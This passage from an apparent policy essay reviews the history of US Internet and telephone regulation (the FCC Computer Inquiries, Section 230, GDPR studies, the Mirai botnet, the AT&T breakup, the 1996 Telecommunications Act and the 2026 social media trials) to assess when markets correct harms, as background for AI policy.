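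In the same month, Congress passed the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which barred states for three years from introducing new taxes on Internet access and from taxing online sales more heavily than other sales. Congress repeatedly extended the ban and made it permanent in 2016. The Act did not exempt online purchases from ordinary sales tax, but many online shops did not have to collect it because a 1992 Supreme Court decision about mail-order companies protected any seller with no premises or staff in the buyer's state.

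The administration also put a private body in charge of the system of Internet names and addresses. Jon Postel, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, had overseen the system for years under a government contract, and Network Solutions, a company, had held a monopoly on registering names that end in .com. In 1998 the Commerce Department handed coordination to a new non-profit organisation, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN). Engineers, companies and users take part in its decisions. The department supervised ICANN under a government contract until 2016.

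### The older law behind online shopping

Online shops also depended on laws that Congress and the states had passed for other kinds of trade. In 1997 a customer who typed a credit card number into an unfamiliar website took a fairly small risk, because Congress had passed a law in 1970 that limited what a cardholder owes for unauthorized use to $50. A 1974 law let customers dispute a charge and withhold payment while the bank investigated. The bank or the shop bore the rest of the loss from fraud, which gave them a reason to invest in preventing it, and they could do far more to prevent it than the customer could.

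The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could already prosecute deceptive sellers, and since 1975 it had required mail-order firms to ship goods on time or offer a refund. According to the Framework, every state had adopted the Uniform Commercial Code, a common set of rules for sales and other business dealings.

Existing consumer protections covered Internet shopping with few changes, which supports the case for light regulation. But those protections had once been new rules themselves, and banks might have been slow to offer the $50 limit on cardholders' liability for unauthorised charges voluntarily. Regulators had already dealt with the problem of paying a distant stranger before the first Internet shops opened.

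### Restraint or enforced access

People who have studied this period mostly agree about what the government did but disagree about which part of it mattered. Oxman, then a lawyer at the FCC, calls its policy "unregulation" and credits market forces above all. He advises regulators not to apply old rules to new technologies, and to relax the rules on a regulated service when an unregulated one starts to compete with it. Thierer also credits restraint but puts more weight on the decisions of the 1990s.

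Data firms never needed a licence to start, and more than 6,000 American companies were offering dial-up access by 1999. Early that year, the FCC declined to regulate Internet access over cable television lines. The number of cable modems in use grew from half a million to nearly a million in the next six months. Many new products grow fast from a small base, but the lack of rules evidently did not prevent this growth.

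Other writers give more credit to the rules that kept the telephone network open. *The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission's Computer Inquiries* (Cannon, 2003) concludes that the FCC certainly contributed to the Internet's success. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, has drawn on his own experience to argue the same point. In the 1980s he ran NABU, which delivered a home computer service over cable television lines. It was much faster than any service over a telephone line, but each cable company could decide whether to carry it. NABU failed, while America Online grew over telephone lines that anyone could use. Start-ups fail for many reasons, so this example illustrates Wheeler's argument more than it proves it.

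Werbach points out in *The Federal Computer Commission* that FCC rules have affected every personal computer ever made. He rejects the common belief that the computer industry thrived because government left it alone.

Both sides cite the Computer Inquiries, but Blevins (2016), in *The FCC and the “Pre-Internet”*, thinks both overrate them. The FCC adopted the best-known rules from the Inquiries only in 1980, when data services were already growing. Blevins argues that less famous cases in the 1960s and 1970s did more, by letting customers attach their own devices, connect private networks and resell capacity on their lines. He thinks the threat of competition did the most to make AT&T improve its service.

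The first inquiry helped mainly by putting on public record computer companies' complaints about how badly the telephone network suited them. AT&T began to respond before the FCC had ruled on anything. In 1970, for example, it cut the minimum charge for a call from three minutes to one, which helped customers whose computers sent data in short bursts. Blevins concludes that the open Internet depended on "aggressive regulatory enforcement" of the rules for the physical network, and that people who cite the inquiries as a triumph of deregulation forget that this network remained heavily regulated throughout.

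The Free State Foundation (2009), a free-market think tank, answered Cannon by arguing that broadband companies no longer have the market power that worried the FCC at the time of the inquiries. The foundation thus accepts that the FCC once had a monopoly to worry about. Its argument may be a reason to drop the old rules later, but it doesn't show that they were unnecessary when most homes could reach the Internet only through a single telephone company.

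The two readings are closer than their slogans suggest. Oxman himself attributes the Internet's reach to the openness of the telephone network, "mandated by the FCC". He, Werbach and Cannon all worked in the same FCC office and may have been inclined to think well of its decisions, but the history in their papers supports the conclusion that restraint worked for online services because anyone could start one, which was possible because regulators stopped the telephone companies from shutting them out. Nobody knows how the Internet would have developed if the FCC had only left online services alone or only constrained the telephone companies.

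These rules mostly governed prices, access to lines and the terms of competition. Almost none concerned safety, and the main exception was Part 68, which required that equipment not damage the network. The government did not consider safety tests for websites and reject them, so the Internet's success is weak evidence about how such tests would affect AI.

### The Internet of 1997 and the six conditions

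The six conditions under which markets tend to correct harm held fairly well for the Internet of 1997:

| Condition | Did it hold? | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Those harmed can refuse or get compensation | Mostly | Households could stay offline, and card users could recover their losses. Victims of defamation or copying had not chosen to take part. |
| People soon see the harm and trace it | Partly | A false charge appeared on the next card statement. Anonymous users were hard to identify, and few people knew what data websites collected about them. |
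| The firm can pay | Mostly | Many start-ups had little money, but a typical loss was the price of one purchase. |
| The harm can be undone before it recurs | Mostly | Shops could refund payments and services could delete posts. Nobody could call back a copied file or a leaked secret. |
| Existing law applies | Partly | Contract, fraud and card law covered online sales. Section 230 blocked most claims against services over what their users posted. |
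| Customers can switch to rivals | Yes for Internet providers, rarely for telephone lines | By 1998 more than 95 percent of Americans had at least four local Internet providers to choose from. |

Government contributed to several of the good results. Customers could switch providers because the telephone company had to sell lines to every provider, and the card rules made the typical loss small for the customer and easy to recover. Government deliberately made the fifth condition worse. Courts were already hearing claims against online services when Congress barred those claims, because it thought the growth of the services justified doing so.

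The table also describes ordinary use, and its conditions held less well for attacks on the network itself. In 1988, Robert Tappan Morris released a program that disrupted computers whose owners had never dealt with him. The owners noticed within hours and investigators soon traced the program to him, but he was a graduate student and could not have paid for the damage. The program destroyed no files, and the owners could afford to clean up their machines.

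## What light regulation of the Internet produced

Most people who use the Internet are much better off for it. National statistics barely count free services such as search, so the economists Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being*, asked Americans how much money they would want to give up a type of service for a year. The median answer was $17,530 for search engines, $8,414 for e-mail and $322 for social media. Most of the choices were hypothetical, and people who really lost every search engine would find ways to manage. But even a tenth of the figure for search engines would be a large benefit from a free service.

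These gains are weak evidence for American policy in particular, because a German can use the same search engines as an American. A clearer difference is where the companies are based. According to *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (Bradford, 2024), American companies account for 73 percent of the stock market value of the world's 70 largest online platforms, and European companies for less than 4 percent. Light regulation may have helped produce that gap, but the United States also had more venture capital, a larger single market and many of the leading universities, and it might have produced the same companies under heavier rules.

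### How American law helped start-ups

*How Law Made Silicon Valley* (Chander, 2014) makes the fullest case that light regulation helped American Internet companies grow. Chander, a law professor, thinks universities and venture capital help explain why Silicon Valley outgrew other parts of the United States, but not why it outgrew the rest of the world. He compares American law with that of the European Union, South Korea and Japan on three subjects: liability for what users post, copyright, and privacy. American law was the most favourable to Internet companies on all three.

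He asks readers to imagine a venture capital firm in 2005 considering a start-up less than a year old. The start-up has millions of users, who share text, photos and videos, and it will run out of money without a new investment. If film studios could sue it for its users' copyright violations, or if it had to check every post as a publisher would, a single lawsuit could destroy the investment. Section 230 and the copyright safe harbour removed most of that danger at the stage when most start-ups fail.

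Chander also gives examples of stricter law changing what companies and individuals did. Google and Yahoo worried that Japanese copyright law might make search engines illegal, so they kept their search servers outside Japan. A Japanese computer science professor advised his students to publish their software abroad.

These examples show that the law mattered to companies, but not how much of America's lead it explains. The places Chander compares differ in language, size and access to capital as well as in law. South Korea, which he classes as strict, still produced Naver, a search company that has long competed successfully with Google there. Chander warns that a law that works in one country may not work in another. He also acknowledges research funding from Google.

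A study of one court ruling comes closer to isolating the effect of the law. In 2008 a federal appeals court decided that the cable company Cablevision could store customers' television recordings on its own machines without infringing copyright. In *The Impact of Copyright Policy Changes on Venture Capital Investment in Cloud Computing Companies*, the economist Josh Lerner (2011) compared American and European investment before and after the ruling. He estimated that the ruling brought American cloud computing firms an extra $728 million to $1.3 billion in investment over two and a half years. A technology trade association paid for the study, but the design is sound, and the result fits Chander's account of why investors cared about liability.

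Chander describes the American legal changes of the 1990s as a kind of industrial policy, in which Congress and the courts deliberately reduced one industry's legal risks rather than simply leaving it alone. He also says that this policy left other people with fewer protections, through limits on liability and weak privacy law. His evidence therefore supports favourable treatment of new companies better than it supports relying on existing law.

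### What happened when Europe tightened its privacy law

Economists learn more from a sudden change in the rules, such as the one in Europe on 25 May 2018, when the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. The GDPR requires companies to have consent or another legal basis for using personal data, and to let people see, correct and delete their data. A serious violation can cost a company 4 percent of its annual revenue.

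Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, compared venture capital deals in Europe and elsewhere from January 2014 to April 2019. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary by the journal's publisher, reports that the number of European deals per month fell by 26.1 percent relative to the United States, and by about 31 percent for start-ups that depended heavily on data. The three economists found a similar gap between Europe and the rest of the world, which makes it less likely that the gap with the United States came from something else that favoured American companies in 2018, such as that year's cut in corporate tax.

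Their data cover less than a year under the new law, and the effects were larger in the first six months than in the next six. Some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would enforce the law. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) also compared industries that use a lot of personal data with industries that use less. This removes the effect of anything that hit all European start-ups equally, such as a weak economy. Funding rounds that included American investors but no European ones fell by 19.2 percent in the data-heavy European industries, relative to the others.

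Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47.2 percent. The drop in new apps matters more than the departures, because apps that leave the store usually have few users, while nobody can tell in advance which new apps will succeed. The number of apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year of launch fell nearly as much as the number of launches. Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers will eventually lose 32 percent of the benefit they get from apps, not counting any gain in privacy.

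Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of the apps itself. Google announced in December 2017 that it would require apps to be up to date, then did its first big clean-up in ten years. Its store lost 116,654 apps on a single day nearly two months before the GDPR took effect, while Apple's store had no comparable drop.

This objection is strong for the figure on departures but weaker for the figure on new apps, because launches also halved on Apple's store, which Google's clean-up did not touch. However, launches had started to fall before the law took effect, perhaps because developers were preparing for it or because the market was full. It is hard to tell which, because the law covers any app with European users, leaving almost no unaffected apps to compare. In a survey of 650 German developers by Janßen and colleagues, one in seven said they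 had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one.

The GDPR therefore probably kept some new companies and products from being launched in Europe, at least at first. But it took effect in 2018, so it cannot be the reason Europe had no Google or Facebook of its own ten years earlier.

### Why Europe was already behind

Bradford's main argument rests on that gap in time. She points out that Europe regulated the digital economy only lightly before 2010. A European directive of 2000 protected online services from any general duty to monitor what users posted, much as Section 230 did, and the 1995 privacy directive was weaker than the GDPR. Google was founded in 1998 and Facebook in 2004, but no comparable companies emerged in Europe during those years.

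Bradford offers four other explanations: Europe is divided into national markets, its capital markets are shallow, its bankruptcy laws punish failure harshly, and it has done little to attract skilled immigrants. An online bookseller could offer the same English-language books throughout the United States, whereas demand in Europe was split between languages. National rules also divide the European market. In a 2019 survey, more than 60 percent of European businesses called value-added tax procedures a significant obstacle to trade within the single market.

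Chander thinks that early European copyright and privacy law already held start-ups back, while Bradford considers the same period permissive. Bradford gives good reason to doubt that regulation was the main cause of Europe's lag, though she does not measure how much each of her four causes contributed, which she admits would be hard. She also does not rule out that regulation had some effect, and the investment studies suggest that the GDPR later did.

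### Why insecure software sells

Competition did not correct every harm that came with the Internet's growth. Poor software security is a good example because economists have a convincing explanation for it. In *Why Information Security Is Hard*, the computer scientist Ross Anderson (2001) argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad engineering.

One problem is that buyers cannot judge how secure a product is. Anderson applied the economist George Akerlof's analysis of used cars to this problem. Suppose half the cars for sale in a town are worth $2,000 and half $1,000, but only the sellers know which are which. Buyers will offer no more than the average, $1,500. Nobody with a good car will sell at that price, so only the bad cars stay on the market, and the price falls to $1,000. Similarly, a software company that spends more on security cannot easily charge more,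 because customers cannot check what they are paying for.

An insecure computer can also harm people who do not own it. Someone might pay $100 to protect their own files but would hardly pay $1 to stop their computer from being used to attack Amazon. Sellers also care more about speed than security. People want the software that everyone else uses and find it expensive to switch, so the first company to build up a large number of customers often keeps them. It therefore makes sense for a company to release its product early and fix it later.

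Anderson had evidence that liability rules can affect how carefully companies handle security. When a customer of an American bank disputed a cash machine withdrawal, the bank had to refund it or prove the customer wrong. In Britain the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. According to Anderson, British banks became careless and suffered waves of fraud, while American banks spent less on security and lost less. Software companies were more like the British banks, because their licences usually disclaimed responsibility for defects and courts usually enforced them.

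The market did sometimes improve security without regulation. In 2001 the self-copying programs Code Red and Nimda infected many machines running Microsoft's software. Business customers complained, and in January 2002 Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff to put security ahead of new features. The company interrupted its work on Windows to retrain its programmers. Microsoft's customers could see the damage and knew whose software was at fault, whereas owners of cheap Internet-connected cameras often didn't know about the damage or whose software had allowed it.

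### How Mirai turned cameras into weapons

In 2016, a program called Mirai took over such devices and combined them into a botnet, a network of machines that an attacker controls without their owners' knowledge. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) reconstructs its history. Mirai contacted Internet addresses at random in search of cameras, video recorders and home routers that accepted remote log-ins. When it found one, it tried ten pairs from a list of 62 manufacturers' default user names and passwords. Many owners had never changed the defaults, and on some devices they couldn't.

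If a username and password worked, Mirai reported the device to a server, which logged in and installed Mirai on it. The infected device then began searching for others. Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and about 600,000 at its peak.

In September the botnet flooded the website of Brian Krebs, a journalist who writes about computer crime, with more than 600 billion bits a second. The company Akamai had been protecting his site for free but withdrew because the attack was becoming too expensive to resist. The site was offline for days until Google offered protection.

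Three men aged about 20 created Mirai. One of them, Paras Jha, was a student who also ran a business that protected game servers from such attacks. At the end of September he published Mirai's code, apparently to make it harder for investigators to link him to it. Other people quickly made their own versions, and on 21 October somebody used one to attack Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites. Twitter, Netflix, Reddit and many other sites were unreachable for much of the day. Antonakakis and colleagues think the attacker may have been aiming at Sony's PlayStation network.

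The main condition missing was a way for those harmed to refuse the product or get compensation. Krebs had not bought the cameras used to attack him. Fong, Hepler and colleagues estimated in *rIoT* (2018) that the attack cost the cameras' owners only about $13.50 per device in electricity and data. The cameras still worked, so their owners had no reason to complain or choose another brand.

After-the-fact remedies reached Mirai's three creators, who pleaded guilty in 2017 and helped the FBI with other cases. A court ordered them to pay $127,000, which was small compared with the disruption. Manufacturers were much harder to reach. Existing law could reach some of them, as the FTC had shown in early 2016 when it settled a case against the Taiwanese company ASUS over insecure routers, but many of the devices Mirai infected came from obscure foreign suppliers. One Chinese company, Xiongmai,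 recalled some of its cameras.

The harm was only partly reversible. Restarting a camera removed Mirai, but the camera could be infected again within minutes unless the owner also changed the password. Nobody could withdraw Mirai's published code. But the sites that the attack on Dyn had cut off were back the same day, and most of their users suffered no lasting damage.

Competition did not end the use of shared factory passwords on connected devices, so legislators eventually intervened. California has effectively banned these passwords on new devices since 2020, and Britain has banned them since 2024. Giving each device its own password costs manufacturers very little, but they had little market incentive to do it because the people who needed devices such as cameras to be secure were not the ones buying them.

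### Why people seldom switch to protect their privacy

Few people leave a service because they dislike how it uses their data, although in principle they could. Yet in surveys cited by INFORMS, 91 percent of respondents believed they had lost control over their personal information, and 61 percent wanted to do more to protect it.

Comparing services takes too long. *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (McDonald and Cranor, 2008) estimated that an American would need about 201 hours a year to read the policy of every website they visited. Leaving a social network also means losing touch with the people on it, unless they leave too. The harm is also hard to trace. People who discover that a thief has opened a bank account in their name can rarely tell which company leaked their details.

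Some of the companies that hold the most sensitive data do not depend on the business of the people it describes. In 2017 attackers stole the records of about 147 million Americans from Equifax, which collects information on borrowers and sells it to lenders. The attackers used a software flaw that Equifax had not fixed, although a fix had been available for two months. The victims had never chosen Equifax and could not switch to a competitor. In 2019 Equifax agreed to pay up to $700 million, less than $5 per victim.

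Many people evidently do care about privacy, as they tell pollsters, even though they stay. In April 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking their users, who could refuse with one tap. An early count that Bradford cites found that 96 percent of American users refused. In February 2022 the share price of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, fell by 26 percent after the company said the change would cost it billions of dollars a year.

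Both sides can cite this example. No law forced Apple to act, and it had good commercial reasons to offer what its customers wanted. But Apple could impose the change only because it controlled the iPhone, which had by then been on sale for 14 years. Its own advertising revenue also rose sharply afterwards. Two of the six conditions were missing for privacy, because people could not see the harm and could not easily switch. Apple's change mostly addressed the first.

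### Does social media harm children?

The evidence on social media is more disputed. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022), one of the best studies that found harm, uses Facebook's gradual expansion to groups of American colleges between 2004 and 2006. It compares students' answers to health surveys at colleges that had Facebook and colleges that were still waiting for it. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. Because Facebook's timetable did not depend on how the students felt, this is much better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be. But the students were adults, and Facebook in 2005 did not have an endless stream of videos on a phone.

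Orben and Przybylski (2019) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use*. In surveys of more than 355,000 adolescents in Britain and the United States, they found that technology use accounted for at most 0.4 percent of the differences in well-being. Eating potatoes was about as strongly linked to well-being. Critics, including the psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt, replied that the study combined social media with television and girls with boys, which could hide a stronger effect on girls who use social media heavily. A committee of the US National Academies reviewed the research in 2023 and concluded that it did not show social media changing adolescents' health across the whole population, but accepted that social media could harm some adolescents.

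A small average effect is consistent with serious harm to a minority, and researchers cannot use large surveys or Facebook's expansion to identify who is in that minority. The companies have much better data. Reuters reported in November 2025 that, according to court filings, Meta had run an experiment in 2020 in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta then ended the research. The company said the method was flawed. Outsiders could not judge whether it was, so this case did not meet the condition that people soon see the harm and trace it to its cause.

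Refusing to use a social media app was also harder than it looked. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues offered college students money to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok while others stayed on it, but they would have paid an average of $28 for everyone at their college, including themselves, to leave. Many of them used the app mainly because other people did. An ordinary market gives students no way to pay for everyone to leave, and a parent who keeps one child off an app has the same difficulty because the child's peers still use it.

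### The trials of 2026

For years Section 230 discouraged lawsuits over what children saw online. Recent plaintiffs avoided it by suing over the design of the services instead of users' posts. In one case against Meta and Snap, they blamed features such as endless scrolling, according to CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial over social media addiction* (2026).

The first big verdicts came in March 2026. A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect young users from child predators. A day later, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the case of a young woman known only as Kaley, who had used social media compulsively since early childhood. Half of her $6 million award was compensation and half was punishment, and Meta owed 70 percent (Michigan Public, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, 2026). Meta objected that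 teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app" (Michigan Public, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026).

A judge refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta had appealed by July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). That month a Florida teenager dropped his case against Meta days before trial, after YouTube, TikTok and Snap had already settled with him (Constantin, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*, 2026).

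The largest settlement came in August, when Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add stronger protections for children to settle the claims of 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The deal cut short a federal trial in California at which Mark Zuckerberg was expected to testify, as Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports. In October, Meta settled with another teenager during her trial, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026).

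Supporters of light regulation can reasonably say that the courts have begun to do their job. Meta is changing its products even though Congress passed no new law. It could also afford the $17 billion settlement, which is roughly one month of its revenue. But the settlement came 22 years after Facebook began, and many of the children who first used it now have children of their own. The cases also do not resolve the scientific question, because a jury decides whether a company harmed one person, and a company may settle to avoid the risk of a trial.

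### Whether the gains justified the harms

In *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI That We Made with Social Media* (2024), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders say they think the harms of social media were avoidable. They blame advertising, surveillance, the rewards for content that spreads quickly, the difficulty of leaving a platform and the power of a few large companies. In their view, governments could have dealt with these problems while the companies were small, but waited until the companies were rich enough to resist. They expect the same to happen with AI unless governments act sooner.

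Ramzanali and Lenhart call the accumulated gaps in the law "regulatory debt". They take the idea from the programmer Ward Cunningham, who in 1992 compared hasty code to a loan. A company can sell an imperfect program today, but every later addition takes more work until somebody fixes the original code. Governments run up a similar debt when they apply laws written for other industries to new technologies instead of passing suitable ones. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency to deal with data, competition and AI safety together.

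A recent proposal would have the AI industry run its own regulator, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. But FINRA enforces securities laws that Congress has built up over nearly a century, and a government agency supervises it. The AI regulator would have no comparable laws to enforce and no government agency supervising it.

Defenders of the Internet's light regulation reply that it did more good than harm. Rinehart thinks that until recently the FTC and the Justice Department did a fairly good job of punishing fraud and other bad behaviour without going too far. Defenders also argue that many proposed remedies would have protected the largest companies from competition, because compliance costs are harder for start-ups to bear.

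The GDPR gives some support to the view that regulation favors large companies. Bradford reports that the 500 largest American companies spent an average of $16 million each on complying with the law, and accepts that it may have strengthened the biggest technology companies. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites used 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors soon after the law took effect. Small suppliers lost the most business, and concentration rose by 17 percent, though the fall in supplier use was temporary. Large companies sometimes ask for rules that favor them. In 2021 Zuckerberg suggested to Congress that platforms should keep their protection under Section 230 only if they had systems for removing illegal content, which Facebook already had.

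Other rules make it easier for small companies to compete, as the FCC's rules for telephone networks did. In *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation*, Meyers and de Streel (2026) conclude that the effect of regulation on innovation depends on its design. They favour rules that deal with a specific market failure and let companies decide how to comply. They also advise scepticism when large companies want to abolish a rule and smaller ones want to keep it. That advice is more notable because Amazon and Microsoft were among the organisations that supported their project.

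It is more useful to judge the policy one rule at a time than to compare the Internet's total gains with its total harms, because most of the gains did not depend on leaving every harm alone. People would still have had e-mail if camera makers had been required to give each device its own password, and that rule would have been worth having years earlier. The case for the GDPR is less clear, since its benefits to privacy are hard to value and it probably discouraged some start-ups. Making websites liable for everything their users posted might well have done more harm than good, if Chander is right about what investors feared in 2005.

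## Competition in telecommunications and in AI

For most of the twentieth century, Americans who disliked their telephone company had no alternative, so the sixth condition, that customers can switch to rivals, was almost completely unmet. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) reports that in the 1970s AT&T's Bell System had more than 85 percent of both local and long-distance service and 82 percent of the market for telephone equipment. The government first tried to make up for the lack of competition by regulating the monopoly closely, and later tried to create competition.

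### Why telephone networks became monopolies

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, a Minnesota Law Review essay, express this as

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

where C is the cost of producing a given quantity. Suppose it costs $50,000 to run telephone wires along a street of 100 houses. A company that serves every house spends $500 on each. If two companies lay wires and each wins half the street, they spend $1,000 on each. A price war could then leave neither able to recover the cost of its wires, so a second company has little reason to come.

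Telephones also have a network effect, meaning each customer gains when others join. Ten subscribers can form 45 pairs of callers, and a hundred can form 4,950. If two companies' customers cannot call each other, newcomers tend to join the larger network even if its service is worse.

The two problems need different remedies. Requiring companies to connect their networks removes most of the larger company's advantage, because a subscriber to either can then reach everybody, but it doesn't reduce the cost of a second set of wires. Brookings' *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell. What have we learned in 150 years?* (2026) describes the resulting bargain, in which each area had one network, whose owner had to connect with other networks and serve everyone on equal terms.

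### What slow regulators cost

Close regulation kept some useful services off the market for years. Hausman (1997), in *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*, estimated what consumers lost from two of these delays.

AT&T asked the FCC in 1981 for permission to build voicemail into its local network. The FCC refused because its rules from the Computer Inquiries required AT&T to offer such services through a separate company. The court settlement that broke up AT&T then barred the local phone companies from offering voicemail until 1988. They introduced it in 1990, five to seven years later than they otherwise would have.

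To value a service, Hausman estimates the price at which nobody would buy it. In his most cautious version, voicemail cost about $8 a month and nobody would have bought it at about $13. If demand falls steadily between those prices, the average subscriber gains $2.50 a month, or $30 a year, which is $480 million a year for 16 million subscribers. His main estimate is higher, at $1.27 billion, because it allows for customers who would have paid far more than $13.

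The delay in introducing mobile telephones caused a much larger loss. The technology was ready by the early 1970s, but the FCC spent years deciding whether AT&T should have the only licence, compete with others or stay out. Service began in Chicago in 1983, when people in Japan and Scandinavia were already using equipment that AT&T's laboratories had invented. Hausman puts the total cost to American consumers at close to $100 billion.

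Hausman's figure is probably too high. He assumes that mobile service would have cost 50 percent more in 1983 than in 1994 if it had started a decade earlier. Gregory Rosston, an FCC economist who commented on the paper, pointed out that a handset cost $2,600 in 1983 and $250 in 1991. Few people would have bought one in 1975. Rosston also noted that the FCC's decisions of 1974 and 1975 would have given the service to a single operator, so the delay produced some competition. But another commentator, the economist Ariel Pakes, found even Hausman's lower estimates large enough to serve as a "wake-up call" to the FCC.

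State regulation had similar effects. *Telecommunications Regulation and New Services* studied Indiana, where regulators limited the telephone company's rate of return. After they relaxed this limit, the company created new services three times as fast, and approval delays almost disappeared.

These cases are good evidence for Thierer's argument that the losses from regulation are easy to overlook. Around the time of its breakup, AT&T predicted about a million mobile subscribers by 1999, but there were already 42 million by the end of 1996. The FCC was trying to stop a monopolist from using its telephone income to undercut rivals, and it had to decide who could use scarce radio frequencies. The delays are a warning about slow approval of any kind, but they provide little evidence about the value of safety tests, because the FCC was not testing whether voicemail was safe.

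### What the breakup of AT&T did for innovation

The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974. It accused the company of refusing to connect rivals' equipment and long-distance services to its local networks, and of steering most of its equipment purchases to its subsidiary Western Electric. AT&T settled in 1982, and on 1 January 1984 its local telephone companies became seven independent regional firms, known as the Baby Bells. They had to give every long-distance company equal access to their customers, and they could not make equipment.

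The Baby Bells soon bought more of their equipment from other companies. Western Electric's share of their equipment purchases fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986, and the number of American companies making telephone equipment rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987.

Watzinger and Schnitzer measured the effect on innovation by comparing patents in technologies where Bell had been active with patents in similar technologies where it had not. After the breakup, patents in the first group grew by 19 percent a year relative to the second, or about 1,065 extra patents annually. Research spending in the industry also rose, so it is less likely that companies were simply patenting more of their existing work. The margin of error is wide, from 7 to 31 percent, and a patent does not show that an invention is useful.

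After the breakup, the number of patents from Bell Laboratories, which had invented the transistor, fell by about a quarter (ProMarket, 2023), but the number of its most important inventions did not fall. Many people had feared that the breakup would ruin the laboratory.

An earlier remedy, a 1956 settlement requiring Bell to license its existing patents free of charge, had worked less well. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, found that it increased innovation only outside telecommunications. This was probably because rivals could now copy Bell's equipment but still could not sell it to Bell's local companies or connect it to their lines.

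The breakup left each Baby Bell with a regional monopoly on local service, while MCI and Sprint competed with AT&T for long-distance service, according to RCR Wireless' *The 1983 breakup of the Bell System*. The government had separated local service, the part of the business that was hardest to duplicate, from the parts that other companies could enter, and it kept regulating the local monopolies.

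### The Telecommunications Act of 1996

Congress then tried to bring competition to local service as well. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required the established local companies to lease parts of their networks to newcomers at prices based on cost, and to sell them complete services at wholesale rates. The Baby Bells could offer long-distance service to their own customers only after completing a 14-point checklist of steps to open their local markets.

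Hundreds of new carriers started up, many with borrowed money, and many soon failed. Covad, NorthPoint and Rhythms, which leased telephone lines to sell fast Internet access, all filed for bankruptcy in 2001. Telecommunications and equipment companies cut about 380,000 jobs between March 2001 and May 2004. Meanwhile the Baby Bells merged. One of them, SBC, bought two others, then bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name. It bought another Baby Bell the next year.

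Wheeler, the former FCC chairman, sums up the result as "scale won" in Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026). He thinks that the Act was right to focus on chokepoints, the parts of a network that competitors cannot do without, but that the government needed to keep watching them after the law passed.

Hausman objected to the leasing prices at the time, and he repeats the point in *The Effect of Sunk Costs in Telecommunications Regulation*. Suppose a telephone company spends $100 million on each of two new services. One fails, and the other could earn $250 million, enough to cover both. If the company has to lease the successful service to rivals for what it cost, it gets back $100 million and loses the other $100 million. A company that expects this may decide not to try either service.

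Hausman had testified for the local companies, but that does not make his argument wrong. Rosston replied that the FCC's method let state regulators raise the leasing price to allow for risk. Pakes thought the rules probably would slow innovation, though he found Hausman's analysis of the alternatives seriously incomplete. European evidence tends to support Hausman. In *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries*, Grajek and Röller (2012) examined more than 70 operators in 20 countries over ten years and found that rules requiring access to networks reduced investment by individual carriers and by the industry as a whole.

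Leasing rules can lower prices as well as investment. The economist Thomas Philippon, using figures from the comparison site Cable, reported that an average broadband connection cost $68 a month in the United States in 2018, compared with $31 in France and $37 in Germany. French regulators had enforced leasing, and from 2002 the start-up Free used leased lines to sell broadband for €29.99 a month. The FCC had dropped most leasing requirements for broadband by 2005. American incomes are higher and homes are further apart, so policy cannot explain the whole price gap. However, the law professor Christopher Yoo found in 2014 that American carriers invested more than twice as much per household as European ones, and that fast connections reached 82 percent of American homes but only 54 percent of European ones.

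In the United States, most of the lasting competition came from companies with their own networks. Hausman and Sidak, in *Telecommunications Regulation*, credit mobile telephones and the cable companies, which began to sell voice and broadband over lines they had built for television. Technological change weakened the natural monopoly more than the leasing rules did.

### Chips, cloud, models and applications

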